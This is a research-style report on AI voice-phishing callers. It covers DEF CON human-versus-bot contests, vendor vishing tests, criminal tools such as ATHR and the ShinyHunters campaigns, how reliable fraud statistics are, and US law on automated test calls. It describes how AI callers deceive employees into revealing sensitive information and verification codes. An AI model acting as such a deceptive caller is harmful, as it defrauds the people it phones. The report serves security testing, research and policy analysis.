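In 2024 JC and Stephanie Carruthers competed against an AI caller built by Perry Carpenter and Lisa Flynn. Each side had 22 minutes. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, gives the score:

| | Objectives | Points | Points per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 1,500 | 125 |
| AI caller | 17 | 1,450 | 85 |

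The AI caller collected more facts, but the people won by collecting more valuable ones. Carpenter attributes their win to a clever pretext that let them ask for the high-value items at the start of the call. The match shows that by 2024 an AI caller could get information out of unsuspecting employees at a pace close to that of two experienced professionals. It can't establish which is better in general, because it was a single match in which the two sides used different pretexts and spoke to different people.

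Carpenter also writes that the people who spoke with the bot had "no inkling" that it was a machine. He built the bot and works for KnowBe4, which sells security training. More importantly, the organisers do not debrief the people they phone, so his claim is a guess based on how those people sounded. They may have suspected a machine and carried on with the call, as many ViKing participants did.

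The first Battle of the Bots followed in 2025, with five teams. According to DirectDefense, whose team won, contestants could monitor and manage their bots from the booth but not speak during a call. The team had to play the audio aloud so that people could follow the conversation and intervene if necessary. This is the only detailed published description of the monitoring requirement found for this report, and it leaves open what would have counted as a reason to intervene.

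Wintermeyer's report suggests why someone should listen to the calls as they happen. One bot insulted the person it had called, and others kept repeating the same question. Neither Wintermeyer nor DirectDefense mentions anyone cutting off a call. Both report that a bot persuaded an employee to open a web page, which was harmless and showed a joke error message. A criminal could have used that visit to install malicious software.

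The two accounts differ on speed. DirectDefense gives a response time below 0.8 seconds for its own bot, while Wintermeyer writes that delay was the biggest problem of the event and that replies often took several seconds. Both could be true, since the winners may have had the fastest bot. Neither account gives scores, so the contest provides no success rate.

Another experiment at the 2025 contest is more relevant to disclosure laws. The jury asked human contestants to pretend to be bots and to announce at the start that the call was automated. Wintermeyer was surprised at how well this worked. Many employees asked no critical questions, and some gave the supposed bot commands such as "Please repeat". He gives no numbers, and the callers had a person's ability to improvise. But the calls reached employees on real work lines, and the result fits the laboratory evidence that such an announcement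 does little to protect people who stay on the line.

The Social Engineering Community announced both the usual contest and another Battle of the Bots for August 2026. Two accounts of that year's event describe only human callers and give no scores. A spectator's report, OneSource's *What DEF CON 34’s social engineering challenge revealed*, describes employees who said their training forbade them to give out sensitive information, then told the caller which communication software the company used and how it handled a stolen laptop. They knew the rule but did not think it applied to such ordinary questions.

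CovertSwarm, a security company that entered the contest, reports in *What the Swarm brought home from DEF CON 34* (2026) that simple pretexts with some urgency and a human touch worked better than elaborate scripts. Urgency is hard to separate from pressure, so a rule against pressure must be difficult to enforce during a live call.

### What company tests have found

Company tests reach the people whose behaviour the client wants to know about, and at least the employer has agreed. Nearly all published figures come from companies that sell the tests.

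Keepnet's *2024 Voice Phishing (Vishing) Response Report* (2024) covers what the company calls AI-based vishing simulations, which it ran on 3,279 employees of 82 clients between January 2023 and January 2024. Of those employees, 6.5% shared sensitive information. The rate was 11.5% in customer support and 7.1% in IT, but Keepnet gives no sample sizes for departments, so the difference may be due to chance. Keepnet states that the client companies consented but does not mention consent by the employees.

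The 6.5% figure comes from a vendor, Keepnet, which did not have people make the same calls, so it doesn't show whether AI callers are more or less effective than human ones. It is also unclear what counted as sensitive, and revealing a password carries a very different risk from confirming a colleague's job title.

A vishing test described as "AI-based" may also do no more than play a set message. In September 2026, KnowBe4 announced a test in *The Workforce Has a Blind Spot, and It's Ringing*. Clients choose a template, upload audio or have a synthetic voice read a text. The test resembles the Arizona State recordings more than ViKing, so a low failure rate would be poor evidence that staff could resist a caller that argues back.

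The US phone company Verizon publishes a widely cited annual report on data breaches. This year's edition found that the median click rate in simulated attacks was 40% higher for voice and text messages than for e-mail (Verizon, 2026). Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives the medians as 2% for voice and text and 1.4% for e-mail, a difference of about six people in a thousand.

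Vendors have overstated this result. KnowBe4 writes that phone-centric attacks are 40% more successful, but the comparison used tests, not real attacks. Keepnet concludes that the median employee is about 40% more likely to fall for vishing than for an e-mail, "all else equal", although different companies ran different tests and the phone figure combines voice calls with text messages in which the victim taps a link. Keepnet acknowledges on the same page that the phone sample is small, and Verizon's researchers wrote that they "struggled to find companies" running such tests.

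Keepnet also reports that 97.9% of its 1,799 test calls in 2026 connected. This figure measures whether the phone system worked, not how many people the caller deceived.

### Deceiving suspected scammers

Banks and phone companies can also use conversational bots to waste scammers' time by keeping them talking. These bots work much like autonomous social-engineering callers, but they often answer calls instead of making them, and the people they deceive are suspected scammers.

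Researchers have made the ethical case for having human callers deceive scammers. For *Dial One for Scam*, Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2016) phoned 60 technical-support scammers while pretending to know little about computers, and recorded the conversations. Because scammers are human subjects too, the researchers got permission from their ethics board. They argued that scammers have these conversations with victims every day, so one more adds no risk to the scammers' wellbeing.

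The argument for using bots on scammers does not extend to help-desk workers, even though they also take calls all day. A scammer who fails to cheat a researcher loses some time, while an employee who fails a company test may face remedial training, embarrassment or a conversation with a manager. Keeping a scammer busy also does good directly, by leaving less time for real victims, but a test call is useful only if someone acts on the result.

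The main danger is that a bot that phones a suspected scammer back may reach an innocent person, because scammers can display other people's numbers. A bot that only answers calls to a number nobody has a legitimate reason to ring largely avoids this. Permission to run this kind of bot should not extend to phoning employees, and its results don't measure how well employees resist deception.

### How the designs compare

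| Design | Who agreed beforehand | What the caller sought | Who learned the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViKing | participants | made-up secrets | all who finished |
| Arizona State | review board | four digits, not recorded | people who entered a digit |
| Blind and sighted users | participants, but to a study in general | a key press | participants, when asked for consent |
| DEF CON | nobody at the company | real security details | nobody, unless the company noticed |
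| Keepnet's tests | employers | "sensitive information" | not stated |
| Calls to scammers | ethics board | the scammers' methods | not stated |

The Arizona State study has the best evidence on real behaviour because it randomly assigned unsuspecting people to different calls, but its messages were recordings from 2017. The ViKing experiment used an autonomous caller on people who were playing a role. None of these academic studies had an autonomous caller phone people who did not know about the research.

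DEF CON did combine them, but as a contest. Teams pick whom to phone and keep dialling until someone cooperates. One contestant told DeleteMe that he had chosen branches in the American South partly for their reputation for hospitality. An attacker would behave the same way, so the contests are good evidence that such attacks can work, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

Most of the harm in these designs was not needed to collect the evidence. The Arizona State researchers measured disclosure without keeping any of the digits people gave, and the DEF CON contestants had plenty to ask about besides passwords. A company test could adopt both practices and have someone listen to the calls. After the last call, it could tell everyone it phoned what had happened without biasing the result.

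### Whether test calls make people harder to deceive

Testers usually justify deceiving employees by saying it prepares them for a real attack. None of the studies or vendor reports above measured whether it does. A 6.5% failure rate on one test does not show that taking the test will make fewer employees fail the next one.

KnowBe4 comes closest to claiming a benefit. It reports that the share of employees susceptible to phishing at its average customer falls from 33.1% to 4.1% within a year. But this figure covers phishing in general, and the company used it to promote a newly announced vishing product. KnowBe4 reports no control group. Employees may have learned to recognise its templates, and customers who gave up on the programme may have dropped out of the average.

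Independent evidence on e-mail is less encouraging. *Uc San Diego study questions phishing training impact* (Çıtak, 2025) describes research on nearly 20,000 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023, in which standard annual training barely reduced the failure rate. Training with phone calls might work better, because employees can practise saying "I'll call you back" aloud and a live call is probably more memorable than an e-mail, but this would need to be tested in a trial.

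Such a trial would not be hard to design. A tester could randomly choose half of a client's staff to receive a test call with feedback, then phone everyone some months later with a different pretext. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the earlier call, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If test calls halved Keepnet's 6.5% to 3.25%, each group would need about 700 people who answer the second call. Keepnet phoned more than twice the total of 1,400 in a single year.

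The trial should also count how many employees report the call and how many turn away genuine callers, since a help desk that refuses everyone is useless to the company. The hardest part would be keeping the control group from hearing about the calls. At Arizona State, one department e-mailed its staff a warning within five hours of the first call. That would help in a real attack, but in a trial it would also alert the control group, and the results would understate how useful the test calls were.

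## Crime reports and vishing statistics

Clients have more reason to order autonomous test calls if criminals are already making such calls. By 2025 criminals had reportedly abused commercial voice-agent platforms, and by April 2026 someone was selling a product built for criminal calls. It is much less clear how often criminals use these tools on real victims, because fraud statistics rarely record whether the caller was a person or a machine.

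### ShinyHunters

ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. In *ShinyHunters Calling*, written for the security company EclecticIQ, Büyükkaya (2025) reports that the group's affiliates abused two voice-agent platforms, Vapi and Bland, to automate vishing calls at scale. The software reportedly adapted its story to the victim's answers, which would make it a fully autonomous caller.

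The published evidence for this is thin. The illustrations are a workflow diagram and screenshots of Bland's product, including its conversation design tool and voice menu. Büyükkaya doesn't provide a transcript of an AI call, say how many calls were made, or cite a victim who spoke to the software. The only recorded example comes from a "press-one" service, which plays a message and waits for the victim to press a key, much like the Arizona State recordings. EclecticIQ may have better evidence that it chose not to publish.

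The same report includes a Telegram message in which the group's leader, known as ShinyCorp, credits the vishing calls solely to members of Scattered Spider, a loose network of young hackers. This doesn't rule out AI, since those members could have used Bland, and a criminal's public statements are not very reliable. But ShinyCorp also chose recruits for their proven skill at deceiving people by phone, which would matter less if software made most of the calls. The group most likely used both AI and human callers and relied mainly on the humans, though nobody outside it can say in what proportion.

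Callers posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to connect the attackers' software to their company's customer database. The group took 26 gigabytes of user account data from one airline, along with contact and flight records, and ShinyCorp offered stolen airline data for up to $1 million per company. Büyükkaya does not tie any of these thefts to a particular AI call.

The callers stayed calm and cooperative instead of creating urgency, which is further evidence that a test without pressure can be realistic. Once inside a company's systems, the group used the company's own calling feature to phone its customers. A carrier would have seen an established business calling its customers, so checks on the carrier's new customers would not have helped.

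### Later campaigns

In early 2026 a group using the ShinyHunters name broke into more companies by phone. CyberScoop's *A new wave of ‘vishing’ attacks is breaking into SSO accounts* describes the tools, which let a caller match the pages in the victim's web browser to what the caller is saying. Okta, whose login service the attackers imitated, found several such kits built for "voice phishing operators". As with Work Panel, the console for vishing crews, the developers had automated the website but left the calls to other people.

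People seem to have made the calls in this campaign, because the tool they used helps a caller keep a conversation in step with a web page. CyberScoop's account also doesn't mention synthetic voices, though this is weak evidence because victims may not have noticed them and reporters may not have asked. We can't assume that the earlier claim about Bland applies to this campaign, since researchers had not confirmed that it was the same group and criminals can adopt any name they like.

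The next wave of attacks was on the investment industry. In early August 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that a group they track as UNC6671 had targeted dozens of US financial firms in the preceding weeks. *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, links the group to the extortion brands Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Blackstone, CME and Other Wall Street Firms in Phone-Based Scam* lists Blackstone, KKR, CME Group and Moody's among the targets.

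A firm targeted by vishing callers has not necessarily been breached. Stanciuc (2026), in *Hackers hit Wall Street's biggest names with a phone-call scam*, writes that the callers posed as IT staff to steal logins and that no breaches had been confirmed as of 7 August. SecureLogix's *Extortion groups vish financial firms*, a repost of a news report, describes attackers breaking into firms. Google did not name those firms, so both accounts could be right.

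Some coverage called these AI attacks. InvestmentNews' *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (2026) states that hackers used AI voice cloning and cites Bloomberg for its account of the attacks. In Fortune's *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks* (2026), unnamed people describe vishing as a crime in which attackers "use technology to mimic voices", which sounds as much like a definition of vishing as a finding about these calls.

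OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Attacks Target Major Wall Street Firms* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, reports that the attackers impersonated executives with cloned voices. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. It also fits poorly with Stanciuc's account, because an attacker posing as an IT technician whose voice the employee doesn't know has no need to clone one. The hedge funds and the private equity firms may have received different calls, though Two Sigma and Citadel appear in both sets of reports.

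Randall (2026), in *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier*, writes that AI is "supercharging" such attacks, but he supports this only with a survey and general remarks from Mutare, which sells voice security. The report that SecureLogix reposted calls the techniques crude and "tried and tested". So the public case that attackers use voice cloning relies largely on unnamed people. Even if they are right, a cloned voice would not show that software ran the conversation.

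Counts of AI crimes based on press reports or incident databases are likely to have this problem. They will list the August attacks as AI voice cloning, and a later reader could easily take the attacks as evidence of autonomous callers.

### ATHR

ATHR is better evidence that criminals want autonomous callers. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes it as a platform sold in criminal networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. It is designed for callback phishing, in which a message leads the victim to phone the attacker. The message is an e-mail with a false security alert and a phone number. A human or an AI agent answers the call, and the AI agent follows a fixed series of steps to obtain a verification code. One operator can therefore run several campaigns without hiring trained callers.

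A buyer who keeps 90% of the profits has to make about $4,450 to recover the fee, which gives some idea of what the seller expects buyers to earn. The 10% share also gives the seller a direct financial interest in every theft, whereas a general voice company earns the same per minute whether or not a call is fraudulent.

ATHR's calls run on Asterisk, phone software that ordinary call centres also use. The operators run the software themselves, as with the Mexican fraud product CallFlow, so no voice-agent platform can close their account. Abnormal AI doesn't say who supplies the language model and the voice, so an outside AI company may still process part of each conversation.

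Controls on outgoing calls, such as hourly limits and checks on the caller's displayed number, do not stop attacks by this route because the victim places the call. The attacker still needs a working phone number and a way to deliver e-mail, so the telephony provider can disconnect the number after a complaint and the e-mail provider can block the message. Abnormal AI, which sells e-mail filtering, recommends better filtering.

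A screenshot of ATHR's dashboard shows 243 interactions, 12 active sessions and 87% "campaign utilization", none of which is a count of victims. An interaction could be a visit to a fake web page, a call that ended after five seconds or the seller's own test, and a seller has an obvious reason to advertise with a busy screen. The product also lets humans answer the calls, so the figures may include calls that the AI didn't handle. Like CallFlow, ATHR proves that someone has built an autonomous caller for criminals, but it doesn't show how many people the caller has deceived.

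### What the main figures count

The main US statistics come from two government agencies and two security companies. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) adds up complaints filed with the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, collects reports from consumers and other organisations. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security firm. CrowdStrike monitors its customers' systems and publishes growth rates, which appear in Digiworld's *442% increase in vishing as GenAI-driven social engineering attacks increase* and KnowBe4's *Vishing and Device Code Phishing Are Surging* (2026).

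| Source | Figure | What it counts | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 22,364 | complaints that mention AI | 1,008,597 complaints | 2025 |
| FBI | $893 million | losses in those complaints | $20.9 billion in losses | 2025 |
| FTC | 11% | scams that began with a phone call | reports with a loss and a listed contact method | 2025, except during the government shutdown |
| Mandiant | 11% | break-ins that began with vishing | investigations with a known entry route | 2025 |
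| CrowdStrike, via Digiworld | up 442% | vishing | first half of 2024 | second half of 2024 |
| CrowdStrike, via KnowBe4 | doubled | vishing intrusions | second half of 2025 | first half of 2026 |

None of these figures counts autonomous callers. The two 11% figures are unrelated, since one describes consumers who lost money and the other describes companies that hackers broke into. The 40% gap between phone and e-mail in Verizon's annual report comes from simulated attacks, so it does not belong in the table.

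### The FBI's AI complaints

The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints from 2025 as "AI Related", with losses of $893,346,472. They accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It would cover a complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading, even if people had run the whole fraud without AI. Fraud that did use AI can also go unlabeled, because a victim who never realizes that a voice was synthetic will not mention AI. The FBI suggests that many victims of investment scams do not know how far AI was involved.

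Most of the AI-related losses have little to do with phone calls. Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, from 4,356 complaints, an average of about $145,000 each. The FBI describes criminals using AI in these scams to write thousands of different chat messages and to create videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives.

The FBI's closest figure for cloned voices is its estimate for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, about 0.6% of the AI-related losses. Companies reported losing another $30 million to AI-related business e-mail compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI mentions both generated e-mails and cloned voices in this category but does not separate them. It gives no figure for conversations that software conducted by itself.

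The breakdown is also incomplete. The AI-related complaints listed by type of crime add up to only 13,496, so 8,868, or 40%, are missing. The missing complaints account for only about $95 million in losses, or 11% of the total. Analysts may not have classified them, since about 240,000 of the million complaints of all kinds are also missing from the general list. But under the FBI's definitions, the AI label becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type, so every complaint with the label should have one.

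The report has no vishing category either. "Phishing/Spoofing" combines e-mails, text messages and phone calls, with 191,561 complaints and $216 million in losses. Fraudsters who pose as technical support or government officials often phone their victims, but the FBI counts these crimes separately, at $2.1 billion and $798 million, whatever the means of contact. Each complaint has only one crime type, so nobody can total the phone cases. Of the phishing and spoofing complaints, 803 (0.4%) mention AI.

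The FBI did not record whether complaints involved AI in earlier years, so these figures cannot show whether AI-related crime is growing. Some people also file more than one complaint, though the FBI tries to remove duplicate losses.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a larger number, the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025. The group estimates total losses at $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The AI estimate seems to be the FBI's $893 million for AI-related complaints, multiplied by the same 7.1 to account for unreported crime. This scaling assumes that victims report AI-related fraud as often as other fraud, and it multiplies any mislabelled cases along with the real ones. The FBI's total also already includes the complaints that mention AI, although the summary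 says that AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion.

### Phone fraud in the FTC's data

The FTC's data is more useful for phone fraud because the agency asks how the scammer first reached the victim. In 2025, 11% of reports with a loss listed a phone call, compared with 31% for a website or app, 28% for social media, 10% for e-mail and 7% for text messages. These shares exclude reports with no contact method and those where people wrote in a different one.

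Phone calls accounted for $1.1 billion of reported fraud losses in 2025 and social media for $2.1 billion, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). Losses to all fraud totaled $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, so phone calls made up 7% of the total. But the five main contact methods together account for only about $5.5 billion, and the contact method for the other $10 billion is missing or falls outside those five. Phone calls make up 20% of the $5.5 billion.

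Even the $1.1 billion does not measure vishing, because it includes scams that began with a call and continued by other means, and leaves out those that began elsewhere and moved to the phone. ATHR's victims, for example, would probably name e-mail as the contact method, although the theft happens during a call. An employee who gives a company login to someone posing as a technician may never contact a consumer agency. The phone calls in this data can also include recordings, calls from people in call centres and calls from AI agents.

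The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) explains that its figures also come from unverified reports, not from a survey of the population. The agency collected no reports during the government shutdown in 2025. Its database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding the FBI's and the FTC's totals together could count the same fraud twice.

Unreported fraud is a bigger problem. The FTC cites a study by K. B. Anderson that found only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. Taken literally, that figure implies multiplying the number of reports by 21, three times the factor the Consumer Federation of America seems to apply to dollar losses. The two factors are not directly comparable, because people are probably more likely to report large losses than small ones. Still, any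 estimate of total phone fraud depends heavily on the multiplier used.

The National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) analyses 1,376 complaints to its fraud website. About a quarter began with a phone call, more than twice the FTC's share, but that was 42% below the previous year's level. The League warns that its complaints are not a representative sample, so the fall may not reflect a national trend. It is still some reason to doubt that all phone fraud is rising steeply.

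People aged 80 and over lost more in total to phone fraud than to fraud through any other contact method, while every younger group lost the most through social media. Security tests reach employees, few of whom are that old, so better-prepared employers would do little to help these victims.

Both agencies' figures mostly describe Americans. Other countries have different phone rules and banking systems, and criminals may find it harder or easier to make calls in other languages, so the US shares are not reliable estimates for elsewhere.

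### Break-ins at companies

Mandiant's figures cover attacks more like the ones that company tests imitate. In 2025, voice phishing started 11% of the break-ins it investigated, behind software flaws at 32% and ahead of e-mail phishing at 6%, which was down from 14% the year before. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the percentages cover only investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in.

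This restriction could bias the result in either direction. Investigators may miss some vishing cases because a phone call leaves few technical traces, but others may be easy to identify because an employee remembers a strange call. Mandiant's clients are also not a random sample of companies, and the figure covers only attacks that worked well enough to need an investigation, so it leaves out calls where the employee hung up on a false technician. The 11% therefore doesn't measure what share of companies receive vishing calls or how likely a call is to succeed.

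Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) reports a different mix of entry routes, with phishing first at over a third of the cases where the route was known. It covers a different period and different clients, and may define phishing more broadly. A client deciding how much to spend on vishing tests should not rely on a single investigator's percentages.

Mandiant reports that attackers increasingly use language models, including for social engineering, but it does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". It still attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to human and organisational failures. This does not rule out autonomous callers, because an AI caller that deceives an employee would exploit such a failure. But Mandiant did more than 500,000 hours of casework that year, so it had the opportunity to notice such callers, and it does not feature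 them prominently in its summary.

### Large increases from small numbers

CrowdStrike's growth rates are the most dramatic vishing statistics, including a 442% rise from the first half of 2024 to the second. Digiworld attributes this rise to "AI-driven phishing and impersonation tactics". HSToday's headline, *442% Increase in ‘Vishing’ in 2024, New Global Threat Report States*, omits the half-year comparison, so readers could easily think the increase was over 2023.

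A rise of 442% means that the later number is 5.42 times the earlier one. It does not tell anyone how large either number is. Here are two invented companies that could both report it:

| | First half | Second half | Rise | Additional cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12 | 65 | 442% | 53 |
| Company B | 1,200 | 6,500 | 442% | 5,300 |

If company A saw 2,000 break-ins of all kinds in the second half, vishing would still make up only about 3% of them. Suppose its vishing cases stay at 65 per half-year and then double to 130. That 100% increase adds 65 cases, more than the earlier 442% increase did. The problem can therefore get worse even as the growth rate falls.

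In the National Consumers League's data, complaints in the catch-all category for contact by text message, broadcasting, print or fax rose by 194% in 2025, the fastest growth of any method. But that category had only 32 complaints, while phone calls had 352 even after falling by 42%.

CrowdStrike's vishing count will also rise if the company gains customers or gets better at recognising vishing, even if criminals make no more calls. The two growth rates in the table cannot be multiplied to get the growth from 2024 to 2026, because they leave out the change between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025.

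CrowdStrike does not always attribute the growth of vishing to AI. In the passage that KnowBe4 quotes on the doubling in early 2026, it attributes the appeal of vishing to "human-to-human interaction". The growth is therefore poor evidence that autonomous callers are becoming more common. Criminals could be making more calls because e-mail filters have improved, phishing kits have made callers more effective, or earlier gangs made a lot of money.

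Another CrowdStrike figure is easy to misread in a similar way. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reports an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. That phrase seems to classify the attackers, not the individual attacks. The figure could therefore include an attack in which a person phoned the help desk, if the gang had used a chatbot to write its malicious software. According to the article, attackers mostly used AI to improve methods they already had.

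### How much fraud autonomous callers commit

No published figure supports attributing any particular share of fraud to autonomous callers. The FBI's data do allow a rough calculation of how much reported, AI-related fraud could have involved them. It takes the complaints that mention AI and keeps the categories in which a deceptive phone call is a common method:

- business e-mail compromise: $30.3 million
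- technical support fraud: $19.5 million
- phishing and spoofing: $10.3 million
- government impersonation: $7.1 million
- distress scams: just over $5 million

Together these come to about $72 million, or 0.35% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Autonomous callers caused at most part of this, because the total includes losses from e-mails, chat messages and people speaking through cloned voices. The real damage could still be higher, because the total leaves out victims who did not realise they were dealing with a machine, victims who never complained and companies that treated a stolen login as an ordinary break-in. It also predates the discovery of ATHR and the newest voice models.

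None of the cases confirms that an autonomous caller deceived a particular person. EclecticIQ claims that criminals used autonomous callers successfully but identifies no victims. Abnormal AI documents only a product, and the reports on the investment firms do not establish that software spoke to anyone. The real number of victims is still unlikely to be zero, because ViKing could make a call for under 40 cents in 2024 and criminals can now buy a finished system. The evidence supports treating autonomous callers as a real and probably growing threat, although people still make the calls in the best-documented company break-ins.

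Better numbers would not be very hard to collect. Voice-agent platforms could publish how many accounts they close for fraud and how many calls those accounts made. Investigators could note whether a victim company has a recording of the call and whether anyone has checked it for synthetic speech. The FBI could separate complaints in which the criminal used AI from those that only mention it, and ask whether the victim spoke to the caller.

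Until then, a client that wants to imitate the attacks of 2025 and 2026 should probably have a skilled person phone its help desk. An autonomous caller can still be useful for reaching more employees or preparing for cheaper attacks. However, the 442% rise in vishing that a tester might cite to justify using one does not measure autonomous calls.

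## What the law allows on a live phone call

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no law specifically for autonomous callers in security tests, and no reported court decision appears to deal with their use. Testers therefore have to apply general laws on fraud, telephones, recording and personal data.

A client's permission covers most of what a tester does to the client's own systems and information. It does not replace the call recipient's consent, which some laws require before a call is placed or recorded. A few duties apply even if the client and the recipient both agree. One of them is the biggest legal obstacle to autonomous test calls in the United States, where an artificial voice must begin by giving the true name of whoever is responsible for the call.

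### Fraud and computer access

Under the US wire fraud statute, a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over the phone carries up to 20 years in prison. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that property includes a company's confidential information, so a caller who tricks a secretary into revealing a trade secret can commit wire fraud without taking any money. A tester who calls on a client's orders and reports the answers only to that client is not trying to take anything from it. The DEF CON contestants have no such orders, so they would have to argue that they wanted points and not the companies' property. That argument becomes less convincing as the details they collect become more valuable.

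The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorization. Logging in with an employee's password counts as access, but asking the employee for it does not. The client can authorize a login to its own systems but not to an employee's personal email account.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under this act for good-faith security research. The research must aim to find or fix a security flaw and be designed to avoid harming individuals. A tester with a valid contract hardly needs the policy, though it could help one whose software strayed outside the agreed systems by mistake. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a civil suit. It also covers only access to computers, so it does not protect a tester who deceives an employee, records the call or phones a mobile with an artificial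 voice.

### Pretexts and information that a client cannot approve

Some pretexts are illegal no matter who orders them. In the United States, it is a crime to pose as a federal official to demand or obtain something of value, and a client cannot give permission on the agency's behalf. The tax-authority messages in the Arizona State study show how easily a realistic pretext can come close to breaking this law.

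Federal law also specifically protects two kinds of information from pretexting. One is the information financial institutions hold about their customers. Nobody may lie to an institution's staff or to a customer to get, or try to get, this information about another person. An intentional violation carries up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time.

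Financial institutions have an exception for testing their own security. It covers the institution's officers, employees and agents, so a bank can use an outside tester, though the contract should make clear that the tester is acting as its agent. The exception has three limits:

- It covers only the customer information of the institution that ordered the test. A bank cannot send a tester to deceive another bank.
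- The test has to concern the institution's own procedures or systems for keeping that information confidential. Phoning the help desk clearly qualifies. Phoning customers to see whether they give away their details might not, and no court appears to have decided.
- It lifts only the ban on pretexting for financial information. The bank still has to follow the rules on artificial voices and recording.

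A company that isn't a financial institution can't use the exception. The 2011 experiment in which women phoned employees to ask for the logins to their personal bank accounts would probably be a crime if an ordinary US employer ordered it today, because each employee is a bank's customer.

Phone records have similar protection. Congress passed the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act after investigators working for Hewlett-Packard used pretexts to get the phone records of directors and journalists. The maximum sentence is ten years. The act exempts law enforcement but lacks the exception for security tests, so even a phone company testing its own support desk should have the caller ask for the records of a dummy account.

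### Which US lines need the recipient's consent

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, or TCPA, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Before 2024, a company could argue that the act did not apply to software that holds a conversation. LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024) describes the argument that a human-sounding voice that can converse should count as a live caller and therefore not need prior consent.

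On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). A commissioner's statement published with the ruling gives voice cloning as an example. The ruling also covers some calls that a person controls. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the "presence of a live agent on the call" makes no difference if the agent is using the artificial voice to appear to speak. Human testers who use a cloned voice therefore probably need the same consent as an autonomous caller, while those who dial by hand and speak in their own voice do not.

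Whether the recipient has to consent depends on the line. eCFR's *§ 64.1200 Delivery restrictions*, the government's online text of the FCC's rule, gives the following position for a test call that advertises nothing:

| Line | Prior consent to an artificial voice |
|---|---|
| Emergency lines, including those of hospitals, doctors, police and fire services | required |
| Patient and guest rooms in hospitals and care homes | required |
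| Mobile phones | required |
| Any line whose owner pays for the incoming call | required |
| Home landlines | not required for up to three calls in 30 days, if the caller honours requests to stop |
| Ordinary office landlines | not required |

A toll-free help desk may belong in the fourth row, since the company pays for incoming calls. This should cause little trouble in practice, because that company is also the client and can consent.

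Calls to mobile phones are harder to make legally because the rule requires the consent of the "called party", which several appeals courts have interpreted as the current subscriber. An employer can therefore probably consent for a mobile it pays for, but an employee has to consent for a private one. Once a number has passed to someone else, the previous owner's consent no longer counts. The FCC runs a database of reassigned numbers that testers can check before they call.

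The FCC has long treated giving out a phone number as permission for calls related to the reason for giving it. An employer might therefore argue that employees consented to test calls when they gave the personnel department their numbers. That permission covers a call about a shift change, but it is much harder to extend to a deceptive call from a contractor, and no court appears to have ruled on one. The employer would do better to ask for consent to automated security exercises months in advance, without saying when they will take place.

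Call recipients can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple this if the caller broke the law knowingly. If a faulty call list leads software to phone 200 private mobiles overnight without consent, the claims come to between $100,000 and $300,000. The calls themselves would cost about $100 in fees, at the upper end of Starlog's estimate for GhostLine.

The TCPA applies only to outgoing calls. The FCC notes in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that the act does not extend to technology that answers incoming calls. A test that imitates callback phishing, in which the target places the call, therefore needs no consent under this act.

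### The duty to give a true name

Even if the person called has consented, a pretext that hides who is calling conflicts with the same FCC rule, which requires every artificial-voice message to state at the beginning who is responsible for initiating the call. A business has to give its registered name at that point and a phone number during or after the message.

Unlike the consent requirement, this duty applies to calls on any line, and the rule has no exception for recipients who have agreed to the call. A test call to an office landline that opens with a false identity may therefore break the law even if it needs nobody's consent. Read literally, the rule would also apply to a US experiment like ViKing, whose volunteers had agreed to take part.

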